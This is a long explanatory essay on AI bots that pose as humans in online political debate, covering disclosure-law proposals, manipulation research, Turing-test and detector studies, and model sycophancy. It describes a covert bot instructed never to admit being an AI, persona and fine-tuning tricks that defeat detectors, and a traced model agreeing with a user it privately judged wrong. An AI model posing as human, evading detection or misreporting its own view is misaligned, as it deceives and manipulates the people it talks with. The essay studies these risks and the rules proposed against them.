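# AI systems that pass as human in online debate: one-sided persuasion and the rules proposed against it

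## The problem of arguing with a machine taken for a person

Most political argument on the internet is between strangers who know each other only through text. AI systems can now write well enough to join in, and whoever runs one can give it a name, a life story and a side to argue for. The people who reply may believe they are debating a fellow citizen.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised this worry in April 2023 (on the 29th, according to Bellamy, 2023, *AI and the future of humanity*) in a talk at the Frontiers Forum, a science and policy meeting in Montreux, Switzerland. In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, Harari (2023) expected that people would soon have long online discussions about abortion, climate change or the Russian invasion of Ukraine with bots they took for humans. He said that trying to change a bot's political views would be pointless, while the bot would learn more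 about the person the longer they talked and could hone its messages to shift the person's views.

### Three claims in one

That passage combines three claims: the person is mistaken about who is speaking, the machine cannot be won over, and the machine adapts to the person. They are easy to confuse because all three can be true of a covert bot, an account that presents itself as a person but whose messages are written by a language model. But each can be true without the others. A party could put a clearly labelled chatbot on its website to defend its programme with stock answers. Visitors would know what they were talking to, and the chatbot would neither give way nor adjust to them. A tutoring program that identifies itself as a program adapts to each pupil and can drop a wrong answer when the pupil corrects it. A bot that poses as a person but has not been instructed to defend a position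 may agree with whoever argues with it, so the person is deceived but still wins the argument. The second and third claims can also be true of a human, such as a paid propagandist who studies the audience and refuses to change position.

One of Harari's own examples shows that a chatbot can influence people without being mistaken for a person. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, lost his job in 2022 after announcing that LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on, had become sentient. Harari thought the announcement was probably false and took the episode as a sign of what a chatbot can lead people to do. But Lemoine already knew that LaMDA was a program, so labeling it as one would have given him no new information.

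Harari's wording also changed. In an essay for *The Economist* that appeared the same week as the talk, and which the economist Pierre Lemieux quoted on the site Econlib, he described trying to change a bot's "declared opinions" as pointless. That phrase is more careful than "views" because it leaves open whether a bot has any. By September 2024, in a *New York Times* essay that Picciano (2024) reprinted in full in *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?*, the opponent had become a "propaganda bot". Harari wrote that people who debate one "lose twice", because they waste their time and disclose things about themselves that make it easier for the bot to sway them. This narrower claim is much easier to defend. Someone has already chosen a propaganda bot's side, which is not true of bots in general.

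A reader of Lemieux's post objected that attention is scarce and political content never was, and asked how a bot would get anyone to notice it. Another reader pointed to the "wrong number" text-message scam, in which a stranger chats with the victim for weeks before asking for money, and which at the time took a great deal of human labour. The objection seems right about bots that only add to the mass of unread posts, but it is weaker for places where strangers routinely answer each other, such as the Reddit debate forum in which researchers later ran undeclared AI accounts.

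### Harari's rule and its forerunners

The first regulation Harari proposed in Montreux was that an AI must disclose that it is an AI. He argued that democracy is a conversation, and that if people cannot tell whether they are talking to a human being, meaningful public conversation is over. In July 2023, at a United Nations summit in Geneva, he added penalties. *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he wanted 20-year prison terms for anyone who creates fake people and for those who allow them on their platforms without effective countermeasures. Building bots would stay legal. He thought an AI doctor could be extremely helpful, provided that patients knew it was not human.

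The 2024 essay called for a ban on bots that pretend to be human, and answered the free-speech objection by saying that freedom of speech is a right for humans, not bots. That answer overlooks the operator, the person or organisation that runs a covert bot and sets its aim. Operators can have speech rights even if their software has none. A better defence of the ban would be that it leaves operators free to say whatever they like through a bot, as long as they don't pass it off as a person.

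The disclosure rule directly corrects only the mistake about who is speaking. A bot that identifies itself can still be just as hard to persuade and can adapt just as closely to its reader, though the reader at least gets the chance to leave the debate.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh had already proposed this idea in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015). He called it a "Turing Red Flag law", after Alan Turing, whose test for machine intelligence depends on a machine passing as human. Under the law, designers should build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and every such system should identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. The red flag came from the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person carrying one to walk in front of any motor vehicle. Walsh conceded that the Act restricted vehicles more than safety required,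 and that the railways profited from it, but he thought the public had a right to a warning until society had adjusted. Parliament withdrew the requirement in 1896, and Walsh accepted that a Turing law might also be withdrawn once AI systems became ordinary.

Walsh's examples, which had little to do with politics, were self-driving cars, online poker, computer-written news, and Apple's assistant Siri. When Walsh asked Siri whether it was a computer, it would "neither confirm nor deny" it. Walsh also granted that some disguises might do good, for instance in interactive fiction or, more controversially, in robots that care for the elderly.

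The legal scholar Tim Wu moved the argument towards politics in July 2017, in a *New York Times* column calling for bots to identify themselves. *Please Prove You're Not a Robot* (Gorwa, 2017) reproduces part of it. Wu began with bots that buy up Broadway tickets, then turned to the US Federal Communications Commission, which had asked for public comments on its plan to revoke net neutrality, the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike. Somebody used bots to file comments under the stolen identities of hundreds of thousands of people. Those bots were meant to look like a large number of commenters, not to debate with anyone. A California senator soon introduced what the Knight First Amendment Institute calls the "Blade Runner Bill", which would require the identification of bots on social media. California and the European Union have since adopted disclosure rules that differ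 in scope.

In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that pass as human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He argued that societies have always punished counterfeiters severely because false money destroys the trust on which exchange depends, and that false people will do the same to trust between citizens. He wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along, and to hold companies liable for any misuse of their products. He also hoped that phones and computers could detect a hidden mark in AI output and warn the user. His model was the EURion constellation, a pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes.

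Eric Schliesser, a philosopher and former student of Dennett's, doubted the history behind the comparison with counterfeit money. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) argues that counterfeit money mainly hurt the sovereign, by weakening control over the currency in which the state collected taxes and paid salaries, and at times even helped trade when coins were scarce. Once power passed to parliaments in the nineteenth century, the death penalty for forgery disappeared. Schliesser did not conclude that counterfeit people are harmless, but worried that a frightened society would overreact by building a surveillance system to make sure that nobody ever mistakes a machine for a person, and so lose the openness it meant to protect. Any assessment of Harari's rule should include that risk, because the effectiveness of a rule against posing as a person depends on the means of finding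 out who is one.

Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, revived the proposal for the United States and went further than Harari by asking that chatbots stop using the first person. Marcus was responding to faked videos and telephone fraud, where the deception is a way to take someone's money, but the harm is harder to identify in a debate.

### What a covert bot consists of

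A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a reply one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each piece that could follow the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Training sets the numbers that determine these probabilities, called weights, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. The context is the text the model has before it when it writes, including the conversation so far, and it changes with each message. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator that the other participants do not see.

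Suppose an operator wants to turn a town against a planned wind farm. The system prompt might instruct the model to write as a retired electrician who lives nearby, to oppose the wind farm in every reply, and never to admit to being an AI. The operator's software copies a discussion thread into the model's context, the model writes a reply, and the software posts it from the electrician's account. When a neighbour answers that her farm needs the rent from the turbines, the software adds her answer to the context, so the next reply can address farm rents, perhaps with some sympathy. The instruction to oppose the wind farm is still in the context too. This is enough for a bot to "get to know" someone, and if the software saves notes about the neighbour and puts them back into the context a month later, the model can use them in a new thread.

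An openly labelled chatbot can run on the same model as the electrician, with much the same system prompt. The difference is that the neighbour knows she is talking to software, though she may not know what its instructions are.

A person who asks a chatbot for a paragraph and posts it under their own name differs from a bot that posts the same words. Readers may be wrong about who wrote the post, but they are right that a person is responsible for it and can read the replies, reconsider and answer for what it said. Walsh encountered an early form of this problem in the corporate earnings reports that the Associated Press was generating by computer. Such programs were typically neither autonomous nor interactive, so a narrow reading of the red flag law would exclude them, but Walsh called this a grey area and would still have preferred to know that a computer wrote the reports. The distinction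 becomes less clear as the person does less. Someone who feeds every incoming reply to a chatbot and posts its answers unread is in effect operating a covert bot manually.

### Persuasion and manipulation

People debate to change each other's minds, so a bot's attempt to persuade is not objectionable in itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), calls persuasion rational when its goals are transparent and it relies on facts, reasons and evidence that the other person can examine and reject. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It treats deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

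The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges disagreement about where manipulation begins. One popular test is whether an influence bypasses reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that this is too broad, because people constantly accept what others tell them and rely on mental shortcuts without conscious deliberation, and most of this is innocent. The test also misses real cases. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss and still count as manipulative. The philosopher Radim Belohrad argues that the intent is hidden, rather than the influence. People may notice that someone is trying to influence them but see no reason to be on guard because they don't know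 the real purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also mentions obscured intentions as a common feature of manipulation.

A covert bot that posts only true and relevant statements about the wind farm is manipulative under some of these definitions but not others. The neighbour can check every statement, so nothing obviously bypasses her reason. But she thinks a fellow resident is weighing the question with her, when an operator decided the bot's answer before the conversation began. That is manipulation on the hidden-intent view, and it also fails Akbulut and colleagues' requirement of transparent goals. Under any of these definitions, the account has deceived her about who is speaking.

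How much that deception matters depends on the message. A claim about how loud a turbine is at 500 metres can be checked against measurements, whoever makes it. The value of "I have lived next to one for six years and I can't sleep" depends on the credibility of the person who says it, and here there is no such person. Dennett's comparison with money fits testimony far better than it fits claims that can be checked, because testimony, like a banknote, is worthless if it comes from the wrong source, while a sound argument is still sound when a bot makes it.

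Counting the manipulative tactics in a bot's messages is also a poor way to estimate its influence. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. In both experimental conditions, they gave the model a covert goal in its system prompt. In one, they also directed it to use specific manipulative tactics; in the other, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

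### Measuring a change of mind

To estimate influence, researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. The raw difference is not enough. People give slightly different answers when someone asks them twice, and merely thinking about a topic for ten minutes can move them. So a control group answers the same questions without having the conversation, and the researchers subtract its change:

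attitude shift = (after − before, conversation group) − (after − before, control group)

If average agreement rises from 50 to 62 among people who talked to the model and from 50 to 55 in the control group, the attitude shift is 7 points, not 12.

The size of the result depends on what the control group does. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, the experimental groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, while the control group turned over information cards, which were also one-sided because the researchers had selected them to favour one option. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The same conversations would probably have produced a larger number if the control group had read nothing about the topic, which is a reason for caution when comparing figures from different experiments.

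An average also doesn't show how the change is spread. Seven points could mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest didn't move, and these would have very different effects on an election or a council vote. Marking a scale also requires no commitment, so after the final question Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to commit in principle to an action in line with their stated view and, in a separate task, to commit money.

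## Why people fail to recognise a machine in a text debate

The neighbour who argues with the electrician about the wind farm can judge him only by his messages, their timing and perhaps a profile. She has no particular reason to wonder whether he is a real person, because until recently anyone who answered that sensibly almost certainly was. Most of the evidence on whether she could tell if she did wonder comes from variants of the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a person from a machine.

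### Picking the person out of two

In the three-party Turing test, which most researchers regard as the standard version, the judge talks with a person and a machine side by side, then says which was the person. Both try to convince the judge that they are human. A judge who can't tell them apart will pick the machine half the time, so the pass mark for a machine is 50%. This format helps the judge more than a chat with a single partner would, because the judge can compare the machine with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine.

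Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person as the human in 73% of its games. The 284 participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the person the judge had to identify. Games lasted at most five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Jones and Bergen (2026) published the same experiments in a journal, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and added a longer test.

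GPT-4.5's 73% depended on a persona prompt, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the same prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56%. With instructions only to convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and Llama 38%. The judges were not just guessing, since they picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human in only 23% of its games.

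Judges should pick a perfect imitation of a person as the human 50% of the time, so GPT-4.5's 73% needs explaining. Jones and Bergen think that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and that a well-instructed model can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some judges judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Jones and Bergen also concede that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they, too, had been told to act like a nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

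More time made little difference. In the added test, 205 people played 396 games of 15 minutes each, with nearly three times as many messages. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, scored 59% and Llama 56%, while ELIZA dropped to 17%.

These were all conversations in English with participants in the United States. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less training text and a colloquial form that differs markedly from the formal one. They registered that prediction and ran a three-party test in May 2026. Thirty-six people completed it, each putting at least three written questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. In the end, 47% picked the person as the human, 44% picked the model and 8% were undecided. The prediction failed, although 36 games are too few to settle much.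 Leaving out the undecided, the result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 67%.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take. The Finnish test also weakens this reassuring reading of the American results. Segersven and Henttonen's model passed using instructions it wrote itself, based on the description of the experiment that participants received. The researchers wrote no persona and added only a rule that kept its answers about as long as the person's.

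### Without a warning

Judges in these tests know that a machine is present and can question it, but people on a forum get no such warning. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, came closer to forum conditions by putting AI agents into three-member online teams without telling the other members. The 786 participants ranked survival items, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote something creative together, and only afterwards said whether they thought each teammate was human or AI. They judged the AI teammates to be AI 31.7% of the time and the human teammates to be AI 27.6% of the time, a difference too small to rule out guessing.

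Some of the agents had instructions to be contrarian, which makes the study especially relevant to debate. Participants rated these agents as less supportive and trusted them less, but were no better at recognising them as machines. The neighbour could likewise find the electrician disagreeable without suspecting that he is software. Yan and colleagues did ask participants about identity in the end, and the question itself may have prompted some suspicion. In the Reddit experiment, nobody asked, and users raised no suspicions.

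Many people read a debate without joining in, so they can't question anyone. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 of 251 recruits passed attention checks and were included. They compared pairs of discussions of the same Reddit post, one real and one written entirely by a language model, and picked the real one in 61% of 1,205 comparisons. Accuracy was 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3, although neither model was given a persona. The researchers had expected longer threads to be easier to judge, but length had no significant overall effect. Accuracy was higher for threads of eight comments than for single comments, then fell back towards chance at 16, perhaps because readers lost focus. Only the eight-comment result stood out, so it may be a fluke.

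Single posts give readers even less evidence to judge by. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked 250 people to sort tweets on subjects such as abortion, Brexit and climate change into human-written and AI-written. Accuracy was 61.2% when the AI tweets came from GPT-4o as OpenAI supplied it, and 53.9% when they came from a version the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on real tweets. The original model wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis, but fine-tuning nearly eliminated those differences.

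### Cues that mislead

Most people have an idea of what machine writing looks like, but a model playing a character can change its style, including its message length and spelling. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) associated human comments with emotional nuance, lived experience and grammatical slips, and AI comments with polish and repetition. This is a fair description of some models. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people into four-member chat rooms with fairly small open models, which wrote messages more than three times as long as the people's and made about half as many spelling mistakes. The people told humans and models apart with 72% accuracy.

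People can do worse than chance when they rely on the wrong cues. Segersven and Henttonen scored each way their Finnish judges reached a verdict from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for chance. Judgements based on language, most often on whether an answer sounded colloquial, scored −0.35. In Yan and colleagues' study of teams of two people and one AI, participants were less likely to call a teammate AI if it had a conversational style, although the AI was more conversational than the humans. Fast replies made participants more suspicious, although speed did not separate AI from human members of those teams. Even the better judges can see cues that aren't there. Several of the top scorers in Bouleimen and colleagues' study complained that the AI comments were too long, but the researchers had told the models to match the length of the human ones.

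Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions or experiences in half of them. Questions about human experience were among the least effective at telling people from machines, probably because the models' training data contain so much writing about it. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. A partner who didn't know something that any AI should know was more often the person.

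Typing nonsense to test a stranger is awkward in a debate about wind farms, and a bot, unlike a player in the game, can choose not to reply. Local knowledge might help the neighbour more. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. The undergraduates in San Diego, who could ask each other about campus life, were also somewhat better than the online participants at telling human from machine, though they still picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in 69% of games.

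Even people who know the person being imitated may fail to recognise the machine. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of private messages to build a system that imitated one of the paper's authors. Friends and colleagues who chatted with both identified the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, that result can't be distinguished from guessing.

### Whether practice helps

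Familiarity with AI does not seem to make people better at recognising a machine. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and either knowledge of language models or frequent use of chatbots. Yan and colleagues found no link between accuracy and scores on an AI literacy test. But neither study included training, and Jones and Bergen's judges received no feedback between rounds.

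The players in Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues' *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) did get feedback. Middle-school pupils at a summer camp sat at laptops in one room and chatted under code names with each other and with an equal number of bots, each of which imitated one of the pupils. They voted on who was a bot after every 100-second round and learned who had been real at the end of the game. The share of correct votes rose from 79.3% on the first day to 86.7% on the second, although by then the bots had more information about the pupils. With so few players, chance alone could produce a gap that large about one time in ten (p = .10), but a separate analysis of 215 individual votes found a significant improvement.

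The pupils' tactics also changed. The share of their messages that tested what the bots could not know rose from 3% on the first day to 15% on the second. One pupil asked what colour the wall was. Others coordinated their votes, and one told the rest not to answer questions, apparently expecting the bots to keep answering. So practice probably helped by turning the pupils' attention from wording to the room they were sitting in. People in an online debate do not share a room, and they do not start out knowing, as the pupils did, that half the participants are bots.

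### What text detectors measure

Software might detect an AI that people miss. Yan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to features of team dialogue, such as the use of function words ("the", "of", "but"). In teams of two people and one AI, the model picked out the AI in 95% of cases, so the dialogue contained information that the participants didn't use. But the model had learned from labelled examples of the same agents, which a forum moderator would not have.

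General-purpose detectors work in several ways. One kind starts from the fact that a language model writes by choosing among likely next pieces of text. The detector runs a comment through a language model of its own and records how probable each piece was, given the pieces before it. In the simplest version the score is an average:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability of the first piece, and n is the number of pieces. A high score means the text was predictable, which suggests that a machine wrote it. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled human and AI texts. A third method is to ask a general language model to judge the text.

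Short comments are hard to score reliably because the score is an average over only a few pieces. If the pieces vary independently, which is only roughly true, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of pieces, so the score of a 25-piece comment is four times as uncertain as that of a 400-piece essay. One unusual name or a bit of slang can change a short comment's score substantially. Short comments are also hard for a classifier, since a two-line reply contains few of the features it was trained to detect.

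*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent figures, based on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. Given both conversations in a pair, the commercial detector GPTZero identified the human one 89% of the time. The best general model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did so 78% of the time, and the original human judges 55%. But a forum reader has no second conversation for comparison, and when GPTZero had to classify conversations one at a time, its accuracy fell to 77%. The conversations were also relatively long, the models in them were older than the detectors, and suspicious judges had often been trying to expose the machine.

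The persona prompt made the machine harder to recognise for both people and the general models. When the machine was playing a character, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and the human judges' fell from 69% to 40%, while GPTZero's hardly changed. But GPTZero recognised ELIZA, which isn't a language model, only 59% of the time, whereas Opus was right every time.

The statistical traces may have survived a persona because it changes only a model's instructions, not its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and detectors did much worse on fine-tuned models. In Dawkins and colleagues' tests, GPTZero's accuracy on a balanced set of human and GPT-4o tweets fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, no better than chance, when the AI tweets came from the fine-tuned model. None of the other ready-made detectors they tried exceeded 61% on tweets from any fine-tuned model. Even a classifier they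 trained on the fine-tuned GPT-4o's own output reached only 71.6%, compared with 99.9% for the original model. An outsider would not normally have that output, and training on the output of closely related models worked even less well. Dawkins and colleagues were trying only to produce realistic tweets, not to evade detection, and they cite other research in which deliberate evasion reduced accuracy significantly.

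### What an accusation is worth

Laboratory tests usually contain about as many machines as people, and most online debates presumably don't. Suppose that 5% of accounts are bots, roughly the share that Twitter used to report each quarter, and that a reader judges both bots and people correctly 60% of the time. Out of 10,000 accounts, 500 are bots, and the reader spots 300 of them. The other 9,500 belong to people, and the reader takes 40% of those, or 3,800, for bots. The share of people among the accounts that the reader calls bots is therefore:

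3,800 / (3,800 + 300) ≈ 93%

Before the reader accused an account of being a bot, the chance that it belonged to a person was 95%. The accusation lowers that chance to about 93%. Someone who assumed every account belonged to a person would be right about 95% of them, compared with this reader's 60%, but would miss every bot.

The same calculation works for other error rates:

| Who is judging | Bots flagged, of 500 | People flagged, of 9,500 | People among those flagged |
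|---|---|---|---|
| A reader who is right 60% of the time | 300 | 3,800 | 93% |
| Participants in Yan and colleagues' teams | 159 | 2,622 | 94% |
| A detector that is right 77% of the time | 385 | 2,185 | 85% |
| A detector that is right 95% of the time | 475 | 475 | 50% |

The second row assumes that people would make accusations as readily on a site with few bots as they did in teams where over 40% of the teammates they judged were AI. The third uses GPTZero's accuracy on single conversations and assumes that its errors fall equally on bots and people. Hager and colleagues do not report whether they do. Changing either assumption would shift the figures somewhat, but the last row holds for any detector. If 5% of accounts are bots, a detector must flag bots at 19 times the rate it flags people for half of its accusations to be correct. Accusations would be more reliable if bots were more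 common. In a thread where half the accounts were bots, 60% of the 60% reader's accusations would be correct.

### Taking opponents for bots

The calculation so far treats everyone as equally likely to be falsely accused, but research on Twitter suggests that political opponents are at greater risk. In *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) asked 151 people whether each of 24 accounts belonged to a human or a bot. They expected people to judge accounts that disagreed with them to be bots, especially when the account was ambiguous. The data supported this only for participants who were more familiar with Twitter, although they might have been expected to judge best.

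Bot-detection software may not correct the bias. The University of Duisburg-Essen, where the research took place, said in a 2021 statement that participants mostly used such software to confirm an opinion they had already formed. *Not our kind of crowd!*, a later study of American users, also found that partisanship distorts people's ability to identify bots, as well as their beliefs about what bots are for. In a survey of 452 Twitter users, Republicans were more inclined than Democrats to think that bots exist to influence Democrats, according to the study's online appendix.

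People also use "bot" as an insult, and they can do so without any real belief about who is typing. *You are a Bot!* (2023), which traces such accusations on Twitter, discusses work by the researcher Halperin, who concluded from a small set of comments that talk of bots gives people a new way to attack opponents and may deepen political division. People accused of being bots can't settle the matter by writing more, because the accuser already distrusts what they write. Only some proof attached to the account itself could do so.

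In the university's statement, Wischnewski thought it unlikely that many people would fall for a bot in direct contact, because it would have to seem human and share their opinions, and very few bots did. That was reasonable in 2021, but language models have since made it easy to seem human, and an operator can choose opinions that suit the audience. *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication* (2024) cites research by Ngo and colleagues in which people were less likely to examine an account that shared their stance. Residents who already oppose the turbines therefore have much less reason to check whether the electrician is real than the neighbour who wants them built.

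## What happens to an argument addressed to a machine

Suppose the neighbour takes the electrician for a real opponent and writes him a careful answer. She explains that her farm loses money in most years and that the rent from two turbines would let her keep it. He replies within a minute that she has a point. Her answer has clearly had some effect, but less than she thinks.

### One reply, step by step

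The software behind the electrician's account adds her answer to the model's context and requests the next message. The probability of any whole message is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, and writing one amounts to a single random draw:

next message ~ P(message | weights, system prompt, conversation so far)

The sign "~" stands for a random draw, and the bar means "given". Her answer enters only the last of the three terms and leaves the weights and the system prompt as they were. But the conversation affects the probabilities, sometimes a great deal. These invented figures show how:

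| What the electrician's next message does | To a newcomer | After the neighbour's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the turbines bring the town no money | 60% | 5% |
| Grants that farms need the rent, then objects to the noise | 5% | 70% |
| Objects on other grounds | 34% | 22% |
| Supports the wind farm | 1% | 3% |

In the most likely next message, the bot concedes the point about rent and moves on to the noise. The concession may last in that thread, because the bot is unlikely to repeat its claim about money while the neighbour's answer remains in the context. An hour later, a teacher in another thread asks the electrician what is wrong with the plan. The software builds that context from the system prompt and the teacher's thread, so the first column applies again, and the electrician will most likely tell the teacher that nobody in town will see a penny. A person who did this would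 have to be forgetful or dishonest, but the bot does it because the neighbour's answer is missing from the second context.

If the operator's software saves notes between threads, it can keep her answer after the conversation ends, but that may not help her case. A note that she owns a farm and needs the rent could just as easily help the bot find a better objection next month. Her answer could change the model's weights only if someone later used it as training data.

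Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a change in a model's stated belief in similar terms. They compare its answers y to a question x with no earlier context and with an accumulated context c:

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

On this definition, deleting c restores the original probabilities.

Changing a model's weights can change what a bot argues even when its context stays the same. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave models the life stories of Republicans and Democrats and had them debate. They then trained one of the models further on 2,000 answers written from one party's point of view. The characters kept their life stories but shifted towards that party's views. To change what the bot posing as an electrician argues in every thread, someone would have to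 edit its instructions or retrain its model, which the people it argues with can't do.

### When the model has no side to defend

Harari called it pointless to try to change a bot's views. For a model without instructions to defend anything, most experiments suggest otherwise.

For *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org as conversations with a language model. On that site, two people argued opposite sides of a proposition and readers voted on the winner. The researchers kept each debater's first message word for word and lightly edited later messages to address the model. The conversations contained about three such messages on average. A panel of other models then classified the replies. The final reply challenged the debater's argument in 62.8% of conversations,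 accepted it in 20.7%, qualified it in 15.8% and amplified it in 0.7%.

Real debaters usually met resistance, but the model ended up accepting the argument of about one in five. This doesn't necessarily mean the model changed its position, since a model can accept an argument and still take the other side on the proposition, or it may have agreed with the user from the start.

Only 362 of the rebuilt conversations reached five turns, and the debaters had chosen their own topics and sides. So Elbouanani and colleagues also ran about 150,000 controlled conversations in which models played the users and argued about 62 propositions from a political questionnaire. The share of replies that accepted or amplified the user's arguments rose over five turns in nearly all conditions, though from very different starting levels. When the simulated users argued for positions that suited their politics,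 this share rose from 48.2% to 81.9% for left-wing users and from 8.8% to 18.6% for those on the radical right.

Part of this gap arose because left-wing users often defended positions the models already favoured. But when both groups had to defend the conservative side, the models accepted the argument in 37.0% of the final replies to left-wing users and 10.8% of those to radical right-wing users. This doesn't quite show that the models responded to the speaker rather than the argument, because the two groups gave different kinds of reasons for the same position.

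The preference for left-wing users also changed with the training data. After further training on political articles from Wikipedia, one of the models accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than those of right-wing users. When the articles came from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes, it accepted right-wing users' arguments 1.2 points more often.

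Models and people are often persuaded by different arguments. When the models saw both sides of a Debate.org debate, they preferred the winner of the readers' vote in only 56.9% of cases. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that eight models agreed only slightly with human verdicts on whether real replies would change the view expressed in a post.

Models may also change their answers without being given any argument. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) traces it to training in which people rank a model's answers, because people tend to prefer agreeable answers and the model generalises from their choices. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers, and false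 counter-claims made them change 15% to 34%.

Persistent argument makes models more likely to yield. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a confidently mistaken user who made a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. They tested four current commercial models on 100 questions that contained a false assumption. By the fifth turn, the models had abandoned the correct position, or had failed to state it in the first place, in 25% to 51% of cases. By the twenty-fifth, the range was 65% to 97%. GPT-5.6 Terra did best and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst. Emotional appeals were most strongly associated with yielding, and the model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns that used them.

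For some models, Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning trace, the working text a model writes before its answer. In 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, the trace still contained the correct position. One trace from DeepSeek V4 Pro described agreement with the user as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply agreed and omitted the note. It would be a stretch to call this persuasion, because the user's pressure changed the reply without supplying a reason to think the correct position was wrong.

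*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that how often a model yields depends on how hard the claim is to check. All eight models tested almost always kept to firmly established facts, but yielded more often on puzzles that took more steps to refute. The false assumptions in SPINE may have been obscure enough to be hard to check (one was about how traffic lights detect waiting cars), although 25 turns of pressure probably also mattered. A wind farm's effect on a town over twenty years is harder to check than those puzzles or assumptions, so a model without instructions would probably yield on it.

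### When the operator has chosen a side

A model's instructions make a large difference to whether it changes its position in a debate. In Geng and colleagues' study, GPT-5 debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds, then answered the original questions again. Its stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told the same model to persuade people of an assigned answer to a reasoning question, whether or not the answer was right. The model conceded in none of 702 conversations, while people given the same task conceded in 6.4% of theirs.

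These two results are not directly comparable, because Geng and colleagues asked for the model's own answer after a longer debate on moral questions, while Jones and colleagues counted concessions during conversations of at most five minutes. Jones and colleagues had also dropped the six questions on which models had conceded most often. Still, the contrast suggests that a model's readiness to revise its own answers is a poor predictor of how firmly it will defend an assigned one.

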